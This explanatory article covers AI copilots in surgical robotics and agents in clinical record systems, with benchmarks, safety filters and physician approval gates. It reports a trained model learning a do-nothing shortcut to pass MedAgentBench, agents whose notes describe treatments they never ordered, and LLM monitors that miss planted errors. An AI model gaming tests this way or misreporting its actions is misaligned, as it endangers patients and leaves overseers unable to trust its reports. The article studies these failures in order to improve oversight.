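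Shared control may help most when the person's own commands are weak or noisy. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested this at UCLA with people who steered a computer cursor or a robotic arm with their brain activity. Scalp electrodes picked up the signals, one network decoded them into commands, and an AI copilot inferred the user's goal and helped complete the movement. In the cursor task, a participant with paralysis had a hit rate 3.9 times as high with the copilot as without it, according to the study's abstract, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the same participant used the arm to move four blocks, which they could not do without the copilot.

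This study is also very small, with four users according to Particle.news' *UCLA Study Shows AI 'Co‑Pilot' Makes Wearable BCI Faster*. The user is also the patient, so the study is an imperfect model for professional work. Still, as with any shared control, it raises the question of how much of the result is due to the person. A copilot that guesses the goal could improve the score by doing nearly everything itself. In the arm task, the blocks and their destinations were random, so the user presumably still made the choice.

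### A planner that gives instructions in words

The experimental gallbladder robot from the previous section can work with no surgeon in either the slow or the fast layer. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two learned policies, a planner and a movement policy. The planner takes in camera images and outputs a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects one of the two. The movement policy receives only the selected instruction and produces the motion. If the gripper misses the gallbladder, the planner switches to a corrective instruction until the gripper is back in position, then returns to the task instruction.

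The team collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders to train the system, according to the *SRT-H* project page. In some, the demonstrator began by deliberately missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, then showed how to recover. In one of the project's videos, the robot was about to clip two tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one.

Kim and colleagues then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, all outside the body. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. The test covered only the clipping and cutting steps of the operation, not, for example, freeing the gallbladder from the liver. A fairly unreliable robot could also get this result, since one that succeeds only 70% of the time would get eight out of eight in about one of every 17 such tests.

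The team also ran ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. One version had no corrective instructions, another had no wrist cameras, a third had no online fine-tuning of the planner, and a fourth had a single policy do everything, without a separate planner. Kim and colleagues compared the versions' success, speed and ability to recover, and concluded that the two-layer design made the robot better at getting out of bad positions.

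Recovery matters because an operation is a long sequence of steps. If a robot completes each of ten steps 95% of the time and cannot recover from a failure, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time.

Because the planner's instructions are verbal, a surgeon can also check the current one while the robot works and say a correction instead of leaving it to the planner. A correct instruction does not guarantee a correct movement, so the surgeon still has to watch the instruments.

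All of this would be harder in living patients. When the team poured red dye over the tissue to imitate blood, the robot still performed well, although it had not been trained on tissue that looked like this. But the dye did not reproduce active bleeding, in which blood keeps flowing from a cut vessel, can hide the vessel again after someone has wiped it, and can force the robot to abandon its task to stop the bleeding.

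Breathing moves the target, and Zhang and colleagues set their artificial lung to 15 breaths a minute, or one every four seconds. A planner that renews its subgoal as slowly as the one in π0.7 could miss a whole breath, so the fast layer would have to follow the motion. Living organs are also attached to their surroundings, and disease can leave them swollen or scarred. Finally, a mistake on a removed organ ruins one specimen at most, so the demonstrator could make mistakes on purpose.

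### Where surgical models stand in 2026

Sun, He and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVLA-Bench*, tested four vision-language-action models on eight surgical tasks in a simulator, with 50 trials for each model on each task. The best results were as follows:

| Simulated task | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | π0.5 | 78% |
| Pick up a needle | π0.5 and SmolVLA | 8% |
| Cauterise a spot on tissue | OpenVLA | 76% |
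| Pick up gauze among similar objects | π0.5 | 36% |
| Pick up a needle among similar objects | π0.5 | 10% |
| Clip the correct part of a vessel | OpenVLA | 72% |
| Move an object to a set place | π0 | 56% |
| Carry gauze to a bleeding site and place it | π0 | 2% |

No model did well on every task. OpenVLA, which performed best on cautery and clipping, never completed either of the two multi-step tasks. All four failed with the needle because they did not learn how to rotate the gripper around its thin, curved shape.

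These scores probably understate what the approach can do. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so they do not include π0.7. Sun and colleagues adapted them with a lightweight method and about 800 recorded runs across all eight tasks, compared with the 18,000 demonstrations behind SRT-H. SmolVLA scored 0% on picking up gauze after training on several tasks at once, but 82% after training on that task alone. The benchmark therefore shows that a little extra training does not turn a general robot model into a surgical one, but it is weaker evidence about what a large surgical dataset would achieve.

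The rabbit operations are the most interesting recent test because they involved cutting in living animals. Yee and colleagues trained their policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits and then used it on four others. It completed the appendectomy in three. Each run lasted between 15 and 34 seconds, starting with the first approach and ending with a cut made by an electrically heated instrument. The surgeon did not touch the instruments during the runs. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

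The surgeon had to tell the policy which phase the operation had reached. The team had built a video network to identify the phase, but with the camera they used in the live operations, its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time. So in these rabbits the fast layer worked but the slow one did not, the reverse of the common view that AI plans well but moves clumsily. The failed network was small, though, and a large reasoning model might have done better.

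GR00T-H, a large vision-language-action model for medical robots, did not help with the movements. In the team's simulator, it never closed the robot's jaws on tissue, while the team's much smaller policy completed the approach in 81% of runs. Successful trials in three rabbits on a single day leave a lot unknown, including how the policy would handle serious bleeding.

Bone should be easier for a robot to operate on than soft tissue because it keeps its shape. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records from 21 knee replacements. The model combines preoperative scans with live video and bone tracking, and writes out commands to move, align and cut. In seven bench trials on an artificial knee, it averaged a success rate of 86% across the six standard cuts. That is a good result for a learned policy, but a surgeon would need to be ready to catch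 the failures.

Even assistance with less dangerous jobs is not yet a finished product. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, trained a robot to move a surgeon's camera on spoken request, using about 40 minutes of demonstrations in a phantom. The robot succeeded in all ten attempts at zooming in on a region, at pulling back for an overview and at staying still. It succeeded in eight out of ten at finding or following an instrument, but only five out of ten at levelling the horizon. Successful attempts at levelling took 36 seconds on average, compared with about 10 for a person. One reason is that the policy uses only the current image and keeps no record of where the camera has just been.

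*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about another of the assistant's jobs: robots could feasibly learn to follow the suture while a surgeon sews.

### Limits outside the learned policy

A learned policy can produce a bad command in a situation its training did not cover, and nobody can list all such situations in advance. Developers therefore place limits between the policy and the motors, in ordinary software or hardware, that apply regardless of what the policy outputs.

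A speed cap limits how fast the instrument may move. A force cap stops or softens a movement once the measured force passes a set value, so it acts only after contact. A forbidden region is a volume the instrument may not enter, such as the space around an artery. It works like the virtual fixtures on today's surgical robots, except that it also restrains the agent.

A safety filter is more flexible than a plain stop. It checks each command and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. In a common form, it picks the command u that minimises

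|u − u_policy|², subject to v ≤ k·d

where d is the distance to the forbidden region, v is the speed at which u would bring the instrument closer to it, and k is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose k is 2 per second and the instrument is 4 millimetres from the region around an artery. The highest permitted approach speed is then 8 millimetres a second. If the policy commands 15 towards the artery and 5 sideways, the filter lets through 8 and 5. At a distance of 1 millimetre the permitted approach speed drops to 2, and at the boundary it is zero. The instrument slows as it gets closer but can still slide past. The same filter can also come after the blending rule, in which case it catches the surgeon's mistakes as well.

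The weak point is d, because the filter depends on an estimate of where the artery is, and in soft tissue that estimate comes from a camera image or an earlier scan. If the estimate is off by 3 millimetres, the filter will protect the wrong place. The filter also has to allow for the delay before the arm responds. Such limits are easier to trust in knee surgery, where trackers follow rigid bones, than in the abdomen, which moves with every breath.

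Yee and colleagues used simpler limits. Besides the speed cap, the system would abort if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from its entry point in the abdominal wall, because a larger deviation could strain the tissue there. Under the policy's control it never strayed by more than 0.84 millimetres. Before the heated instrument could fire, five conditions had to hold:

- The policy's output was above an activation threshold.
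- The policy had made two requests in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
- The system was in its armed state.
- The operator's interlock permitted firing.

These conditions prevent accidental firing, but the first four can all be met while the jaws are closed on the wrong tissue, and only the interlock involves a person who might notice the mistake.

Rules can also restrict the order of actions. Lu and colleagues prevent their model from outputting the command to cut until the robot has a valid alignment with the planned surface, however strongly the model's training favours an earlier cut. As with the filter, this protection depends on correct tracking and a correct plan.

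Some developers also train the agent itself to stop. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's planner halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. This is a useful additional layer, but it relies on a learned model to detect the person. The camera robot's results call for the same caution. It stayed still on request in all ten attempts, but a robot that ignored one such request in five would still pass that test about 11% of the time. An emergency stop should therefore work even when the model is wrong.

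Stopping the robot also means someone else has to finish the operation. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position, and a joint limit stopped it before the policy had moved anything. The surgeon completed the procedure by hand. Taking over at that point was easier than it would have been halfway through the cut.

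## How the loop is built in clinical software

An agent that works inside a hospital's computer systems can usually stop at any point without leaving a patient partway through an operation. But its mistakes are harder to see than a robot's. An order for the wrong dose looks much like an order for the right one, and it stays in the record until somebody notices.

### The parts of a clinical agent

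Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe these agents through four components: planning, action, reflection and memory. They offer the scheme as a way to analyse agents and have not tested it in trials.

The scheme has no separate component for perception, which here mostly means reading. Many record systems share data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that gives each kind of entry, such as a lab result or a prescription, a fixed format. The agent sends a read request and receives the matching entries. It can also pass a scan to a specialised image model and use the output, or take a history by conversation, as Google's research system AMIE does. Zhu and colleagues stress that the agent has only indirect and incomplete evidence of the patient's underlying condition and must keep revising its estimate as more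 arrives.

To plan, a language model breaks a goal into steps and chooses a tool for each. A tool is a small program that does one job when the model calls it by name. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents 14 tools. Some searched for lab results, diagnoses, notes and current drugs. Others created medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients, and one saved documents such as a care plan. The list of tools is a safety control, because an agent with no prescribing tool cannot prescribe, whatever its model outputs.

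Dinc and Ardic describe reflection, or checking results, at three scales. Within one case, the agent looks for missing or contradictory data. Across a ward, the hospital tracks measures such as how often clinicians override the agent. Over months, it looks for declining performance or worse results in some groups of patients. Dinc and Ardic advise against letting the agent rewrite itself in response, since a system that keeps changing is hard to audit.

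Memory holds the current case and sometimes earlier decisions, their outcomes and lessons. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues added a memory of past failures to an agent that works on health records. According to *Medmarks* (2026), this memory adds an instruction after each failure so that the agent can avoid repeating it. The danger is that wrong lessons also stay in memory.

### One potassium result from start to finish

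Suppose that at 7:10 a blood test shows that a patient on a medical ward has a potassium level of 3.1 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). The hospital's protocol calls for potassium replacement below 3.5. Too little or too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

The result triggers the agent, which requests the patient's chart. The agent could open the wrong one, for instance by confusing two record numbers. The hospital can limit this risk by issuing a separate credential for each task, which opens only the chart the result belongs to. The credential is also read-only at this stage, so the agent cannot alter the record while gathering information.

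The agent then looks up the patient's kidney function and current drugs. Healthy kidneys remove surplus potassium, but failing ones let it build up, so the usual dose can be dangerous. Here the chart shows normal kidney function and a thiazide, a blood-pressure drug that lowers potassium. An agent that skipped the kidney check would order the same dose, so its order would look correct. A fixed rule can prevent the agent from skipping the check by blocking the order until it has retrieved a recent kidney result.

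*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how easily a skipped check can be missed. Ghafouri made 416 copies of correct agent runs on simulated records, including some runs that ordered potassium, and planted one error in each copy. In 38 copies, the error was a deleted lab check. The test's own grading software accepted all 38 because the final order had not changed. A stricter program that examined every step caught all 38.

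Next, the agent proposes a dose. Suppose the protocol gives 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 below the threshold. The patient is 0.4 below it, so the dose is 40 mEq, with a repeat test the next morning. If the language model miscopies the result as 2.1, the same arithmetic gives 140 mEq. A link beside each number to the lab entry and its time lets the physician check it quickly. Having ordinary software copy the number straight from the record is safer still. Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect in Ghafouri's experiment. Six language models reviewed every run, and a majority of them flagged only 35% of these errors.

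Before a physician sees the order, ordinary software checks it against fixed dose rules. It recalculates the dose, compares it with a maximum, and looks for an active potassium order. An order for 400 instead of 40 fails immediately. A wrong unit is harder to catch because the number is still right, but an order for 40 mg of potassium chloride supplies only about half a milliequivalent, a negligible dose. Ghafouri's rule-based program caught every tenfold dose error, but only 30% of swapped units and none of the wrong codes for drugs, tests or referrals. A majority of the language models caught every error of these last two kinds. Together, the rules and models caught 97% of all the errors Ghafouri had planted.

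The agent now prepares the order. Its permissions let it draft potassium orders and repeat blood tests, but not sign them or change any other drug. The order then waits at the approval gate for the physician's signature. A common error is that the agent never creates the order. When Liu and colleagues compared the failures of two leading models, the main failure of action was that the agent wrote the right treatment in its note but did not order it. The software should therefore read the record back after each write and show the physician what it contains.

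An action log covers all of this. Dinc and Ardic want it to include the data and guidelines the agent used, the options it rejected, and whether each action came from the agent or a clinician. Reading the log helps a safety officer reconstruct what happened.

Reversal, the last control, works fully only until someone carries out the order. If a nurse is due to give the tablets at 8:30, a physician who notices a mistake at 8:00 can cancel the order in time. Once the patient has taken the tablets, cancelling changes only the record, and the patient may need monitoring or treatment.

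### Using a second model as a checker

Despite the 97% figure, Ghafouri's results support putting a language model in charge of checking the agent only if the model can see the evidence. Models that saw just the task and the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and flagged 56% of the correct ones. They did far better when they also saw the agent's tool calls and the data the record returned. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made misreported values harder to detect, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a wrong number look plausible.

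Medical training did not guarantee a better checker either. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size missed none. False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. If one run in a hundred contained an error, only about a quarter of the best checker's warnings would be real. All six checkers were fairly small open models, so a stronger model might do better. Real mistakes may be messier than the planted ones, which came one at a time and were of known types.

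### Reading records

Agents are tested on reading the record to answer questions and on making changes to it. The difference matters when a hospital sets permissions, because a read-only agent can mislead a physician but cannot place a wrong order itself.

*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests only how well agents read records, using 2,931 questions from clinicians about real hospital records. For some questions, the records contain no relevant data, and an agent has to recognise this. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) scores this ability separately. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 on questions whose answer was yes, 0.72 where it was no, and 0.67 where the record lacked the evidence or was ambiguous. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 0.74 on the "yes" questions but 0.35 where evidence was lacking. In the potassium case, a model with this weakness might report that a patient's kidney function is normal when nobody has tested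 it.

An agent that searches a patient's chart better can still misjudge the evidence. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), which compares agents on matched patient charts, found that guidance raised strict success but made agents worse at recognising insufficient evidence. An agent that fails to find a result can answer "insufficient evidence" and be right by luck. Once it finds more of the chart, it has to interpret the contents, which exposes errors that the failed search had hidden.

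### Changing records

Much of the work on agents that write to patient records starts from MedAgentBench, a 2025 test with 300 tasks written by two physicians and simulated access to the de-identified records of 100 real patients. The tasks are short, such as finding a magnesium level or ordering potassium if it is low. The best model at release completed about 70% of them. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues then replaced hand-written requests to the record system with safer tools, and their agent reached 91% with GPT-4.1, by then far from the newest model. By July 2026, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) had reported, in *Cura 1T*, 94.0% for their own medical model and 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Before its medical training, their model often chose the right action but wrote an order that the record system rejected, for example because a required field was missing.

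The test is easier than it looks, so scores above 90% don't mean the problem is nearly solved. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in the first two versions, because many of the patients needed no treatment. The researchers also trained a small model on the second version. Within 200 training steps, it learned this shortcut and stopped completing any of the tasks that required action.

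The corrected version has 508 tasks, and an agent that does nothing passes 8.9% of them. GPT-5.5 passed 77% of the tasks that required action and 93% of those that required holding back. Some of its failures reflect formatting more than judgement. It scored zero on two types of task that require an exact code for a drug or a referral, which a hospital could supply from a lookup table.

Another weakness of the original MedAgentBench is that the agent's orders never reach the record. The test software checks that a request is readable and then reports success. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent the same order to two addresses on the actual record server. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other, but the test would have reported success for both.

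They also ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. An eight-billion-parameter model, set to allow some randomness, produced orders that varied between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 28 of those tasks, the content of the orders changed, such as the code, the recorded value or the dose. Larger models may vary less, but a hospital that tests an agent only once per task would not see whether its orders vary.

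Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by using longer tasks and inspecting the record afterwards. Their 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists, and need 27 tool calls on average. In one task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency reports worsening fatigue. The agent must find the hormone results and current doses, decide whether the treatment is adequate, propose a new dose, refer the patient to a cardiologist and write a plan. GPT-5.5 did best but completed fewer than half the tasks in one attempt. Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of its failed checkpoints, documentation for 28.1%, action for 19.4% and data retrieval for 10%. Most reasoning failures were omissions, such as a missing monitoring plan, and outright wrong conclusions were rare.

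Newer models also make the right diagnosis far more often than they complete the whole task. *KlinikeBench* (2026) counts a task as complete only if the agent makes the right diagnosis, takes every required clinical action and asks every essential question. Claude Opus 5.5 got 90.7% of diagnoses right and took all the required actions in 49.8% of tasks, but met all three conditions in only 28.8%. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 87.4%, 39.3% and 24.3%.

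| Test | What the agent does | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|
| *CliniCARE-Bench* | Answers questions from a record | Claude Opus 5, 0.70 averaged over four kinds of question |
| MedAgentBench, original tasks | Looks up values and proposes single orders | Cura 1T, 94.0% |
| MedAgentBench, as corrected by Mantravadi and colleagues | The same kinds of work, with fewer tasks that need no action | GPT-5.5, 78.7% |
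| Liu and colleagues | Investigates, decides, changes the record and documents | GPT-5.5, 46.3% |
| *KlinikeBench* | Asks questions, diagnoses and takes all required actions | Claude Opus 5, 29.4% |

The rows involve different models and dates, so they do not measure exactly how much harder one test is than another. Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out, so scores on their test would probably be higher today. Still, a hospital that wants an agent to manage a whole consultation should not rely on the 94% figure.

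Part of the gap also comes from the software around the model. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) kept the model, its tools and its budget the same, and added software that tracks the workflow, verifies writes, supports recovery from errors and enforces permissions. It tested eight agents in three settings: health records, administrative websites, and tasks that combine images with other tools. The added software improved the chance of success within three attempts in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and setting. A hospital may therefore be able to make an agent more reliable without waiting for a better model.

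### How small errors add up

Small error rates add up over a long clinical task, as they do in a long robotic operation. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes about 82% of 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰). To complete 99% of them, it would need to get about 99.95% of steps right.

If Liu and colleagues' tasks take 27 steps each, the same formula puts GPT-5.5's success rate at roughly 97% per step, based on its 46% success rate on whole tasks.

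Repeated runs suggest that errors are not random, although the formula assumes they are. If every attempt at every task had an independent 46% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded in all three runs on about 10% of tasks, but it did so on 28%. Some tasks must therefore be much easier for it than others. A hospital could set an operating envelope by looking for the tasks that an agent completes almost every time and excluding the rest. The hospital would need far more than three runs per task to be confident.

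Checks along the way help too. If software catches and corrects four out of five mistakes as they happen, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and all 20 steps succeed about 96% of the time. In the potassium case, catching the miscopied result before the agent calculates the dose prevents both the wrong dose and the wrong note that would follow.

### How the clinical loop differs from a robot's

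A clinical agent needs a way to send a question to a person and pause until the answer arrives. Smoke blocking a surgical robot's camera may clear in a moment, but data missing from a health record can stay missing for years. If the drug list shows nothing that raises potassium, the patient may take no such drug, or another clinic may have prescribed one without it being added to this record. More searching will not show which is true, so somebody has to ask the patient.

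Outcomes also arrive late. A robot can detect within a fraction of a second whether the gripper has caught the tissue, but the potassium agent has to wait for the next morning's blood test. Dinc and Ardic point out that lab results can arrive hours after the first assessment and a specialist's opinion days after, and that the agent must incorporate them without contradicting itself. Meanwhile, a doctor may have given potassium at 7:30, so the agent should reread the chart just before it submits the order. The delay also makes it harder to learn from results, because a normal level the next day could mean that the tablets worked or that someone stopped the thiazide.

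The largest difference from robotics is that errors in a record become evidence for later decisions. After a robot misses a grasp, the next camera image shows where the tissue is, but nothing automatically corrects a false entry in a chart. If the agent writes that the patient's kidneys are healthy without having checked, a physician may rely on that note when prescribing another drug, and a second agent may copy it into the discharge summary. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale within single tasks, where most documentation failures followed from earlier errors. To undo a false entry, the hospital has to find every order, note and stored memory based on it, which is practical only if the agent recorded its sources from the start.

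## The view that a professional should approve every consequential act

On this view, an agent may search records, calculate and draft, but a professional must approve any act that could do serious harm before it is carried out. Many people who hold this view are enthusiastic about the technology. They think the professional adds something that the software doesn't, or doesn't yet.

### The case for a signature

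Some of what matters about a patient is never recorded. A physician at the bedside may notice that someone is breathing harder than yesterday, or that a daughter looks doubtful when her father says he takes his tablets. A clinician writing for Advisory Board (2026) calls intuition "a clinical signal, not noise" and objects to treating medicine as a set of separate cognitive tasks. But this argument only works for approvers who have examined the patient and can add such cues, since a physician who signs orders from another building has roughly the same information as the agent.

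Requiring approval also lets a professional stop an act before it causes harm, which matters most when the harm cannot be undone. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. Those people had a second source of evidence, which a physician who sees only the agent's own summary lacks.

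Good test results may not carry over to the case at hand. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that compared a surgical robot's performance in simulation with its performance on real equipment. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower, so a hospital can't infer much from a simulator score alone.

Finally, some argue that patients should have a person who answers for what happens to them. According to *Beyond the Exam*, an essay on governing clinical AI, tests can show whether a system performs like a physician but not whether anyone can hold it accountable like one. The essay proposes keeping some decisions under human authority however capable AI becomes. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health technology, fears that replacing a physician's decisions with those of autonomous agents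 will eventually break down the relationship between patient and physician (quoted in Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

Better evidence and technology would weaken some of these arguments more than others. If a hospital had carefully followed 100,000 of an agent's dose changes in its own patients, the worry about test conditions would mostly disappear. Better sensors might capture some of the missing cues. The argument from accountability would remain however good the agent's record was, because a bereaved family would still need someone to question. But accountability may not require a professional to approve every act, since a chief pharmacist can answer for how a hospital dispenses drugs without having checked each packet.

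### How far its holders go

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, is the best-known holder of this view, but its policy is less strict than its public statements suggest. In June 2026, a committee proposed that the AMA campaign for a ban on AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. The *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), a preliminary record of the meeting, shows that the delegates adopted a milder policy. They want laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", with auditable data on safety and efficacy. Direction is looser than approval, because a physician's standing instruction to replace potassium according to a protocol could arguably count as direction even if the physician doesn't sign each order.

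Later documents are looser still. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) states explicitly that the aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today, and that physicians help decide which tasks technology can safely support. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* quotes the principle behind the AMA's October 2026 guidance on agents: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA has also proposed billing codes for results that algorithms produce with no physician involved at the point of care, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. Billing for an analysis doesn't mean that anyone acted on it unchecked, but the proposal fits poorly with a strict reading of the June policy.

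Dinc and Ardic come closer to this view, requiring explicit clinician approval for high-impact decisions. In their example, an agent that monitors patients after surgery may fetch lab results and assess trends by itself, but it must consult a clinician before it changes a dose or orders a scan. Even they would let a hospital gradually expand what the agent may do alone after formal validation.

For surgery, Wang and colleagues want co-pilots at levels 2 and 3, with the surgeon still responsible for task-level decisions, and say they are not aiming for levels 4 and 5. This is partly because these robots cannot yet carry out a whole operation continuously. But Wang and colleagues also suggest that learning from experience could drive the robot "toward higher levels of autonomy", so the limit they set may not be firm.

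Mitchell and colleagues support only part of this view. They argue that risk grows as people cede control and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond the limits their developers set. A medication agent with a fixed list of tools would not meet that definition even if nobody approved its orders, so their argument against full autonomy leaves most of the dispute about approval gates unresolved.

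### Which acts get a gate

Hospitals already have to decide which acts count as consequential. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders, describes agents that fill in sets of orders in advance and message-handling tools that can be configured to send replies to patients.

Three properties of an act matter most: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it in time, and how uncertain the agent's choice is. A rough formula shows how they combine. A gate is worth having when

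p × c × h > t

where p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, c is the catch rate (the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer corrects), h is the harm that remains if nobody catches the error at the gate, and t is the cost of the review, including any harm from delay. Uncertainty raises p. Severity raises h, and reversibility lowers it, because someone may still put the error right later. The formula leaves out correct proposals that the reviewer spoils, which would count against the gate.

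Suppose an agent gets one dose change in 200 wrong and physicians catch half of these errors. Stopping one error takes 400 reviews, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of a physician's time at 30 seconds each. That is worthwhile if it prevents a dangerous overdose of a blood thinner, but the same time would be hard to justify for catching a blood test booked for the wrong morning. If physicians catch only one error in ten, stopping one takes almost 17 hours. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on how often people catch errors.

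Here is how six acts might come out:

| Act | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Uncertainty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a repeat blood test | Low | Yes, until someone draws the blood | Low, if a protocol sets the timing | None; the agent logs the booking |
| Send a patient a biopsy result | High: false reassurance can delay treatment | Hardly, once the patient has read it | Moderate: reports can be ambiguous | Physician approves the message |
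| Change a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner | High: bleeding or a clot | Only until the patient takes it | Moderate to high: diet, missed doses and other drugs all matter | Physician approves each change |
| Move the camera to follow an instrument | Usually low | Yes, at once | Low to moderate | None; surgeon can override |
| Hold a flap of tissue under tension | Moderate: the flap may tear | Partly: the robot can let go, but a tear remains | Changes with every cut | Surgeon approves the task and its limits once |
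| Cut the duct that drains the gallbladder | Very high if it is the wrong duct | No | High if the tissue is swollen or scarred | Surgeon approves immediately before the cut |

Some of these gradings are debatable, and Dinc and Ardic might well want a clinician to approve the blood test too. An act can also change category during an operation. Moving the camera is otherwise harmless but becomes dangerous while the surgeon is cutting beside an artery, so the robot should keep it still then. Where delay is itself the danger, the formula can rule out an approval gate even for a very severe act, such as a defibrillator shock, because a defibrillator that had to wait for approval would be useless.

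Sorting acts one by one can miss risks because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. In the potassium case, giving tablets and stopping the thiazide are both reasonable responses to a low level, but together they might push potassium too high. A gate should therefore cover related changes as a group.

### What happens at the gate

The physician needs to see the act exactly as it will enter the record, with the patient's name, the drug, the dose and the unit. The display should show the evidence from the agent's log beside it, so that the physician can compare the proposal with the record itself and not only with the agent's account of it. The display should also include estimates of uncertainty, because Dinc and Ardic want these to trigger a mandatory review in unusual situations.

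The display should also list what the agent did not find or check. For a potassium order, a line reading "no kidney result in the past 30 days" would give the physician a reason to stop. Steps the agent omits are harder to deal with, because if it never proposes a follow-up test, nobody gets a chance to approve or reject it. This is a serious gap, since most of the reasoning failures Liu and colleagues found in their leading agents were omissions. A checklist of the steps the protocol expects, with the missing ones marked, would narrow the gap.

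Accepting, editing and rejecting an agent's recommendation should take comparable effort. If accepting takes one click but rejecting means typing an explanation and rewriting the order, a tired physician with a slight doubt has a reason to accept. Dinc and Ardic want clinicians to have the authority to do all three, but also want the record to include a justification for any departure from the agent's recommendation. These justifications are useful for later audits, but only clinicians who disagree with the agent have to write them. A hospital could instead offer a short menu of reasons for all three choices, let the physician correct a dose directly in the proposed order, and ask for a fuller explanation in a random sample of cases, including acceptances.

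Fear of blame can also discourage professionals from rejecting an AI tool's advice. In November 2026 the AMA decided to seek legal protection for physicians who do so, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

### Time, access and habit

An obvious objection is that approval takes time. A physician who reviews 100 proposals a day at 30 seconds each spends 50 minutes on them. Supporters reply that the agent saves time by gathering the information, and that only high-impact acts need to wait for approval. Mitchell and colleagues point out that finding and fixing a chain of agent errors can also be slow and stressful. The supporters' reply is reasonable as long as the hospital requires approval for only a few kinds of acts.

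The objection about access is harder to answer. Some clinics have no physician on duty at night, and some patients wait weeks for an appointment. For a patient with no physician available, the choice may be between an agent alone and no care. The AMA wants new models of care to improve access "without compromising accountability or trust", but that is more a goal than a solution. One physician could help by approving proposals remotely for several clinics, but would not have seen the patients, so the argument about bedside cues would no longer apply.

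Approval can also become a habit. Someone who has accepted hundreds of correct proposals may stop reading them, and research on automation bias gives some grounds for this worry. Bernard responds that a physician must be actively engaged in any clinical decision, and the AMA wants medical education to preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires. Neither makes reviewing hundreds of proposals less monotonous, and requiring approval less often would probably do more to keep reviewers attentive.

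*AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, published by TechTarget, describes a more radical objection from an August 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA. The viewpoint argues that AI alone will probably do better at cognitive medical tasks than physicians, with or without AI. It predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves and as physicians who rely on it lose skill. Neal Khosla of Curai Health and Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures, who helped write it, may have a commercial interest in this conclusion, just as the AMA has an interest in keeping physicians central. If the viewpoint is right about a given task, requiring a physician's approval would make care worse, and an appeal to intuition would not be enough to justify the requirement.

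### Where the gate sits in a robot

Nobody can approve each movement of a fast robot. Even in the short rabbit operations, the policy took roughly 75 to 170 steps per run. If a surgeon needed two seconds to judge each step, the reviews would add about two and a half to six minutes.

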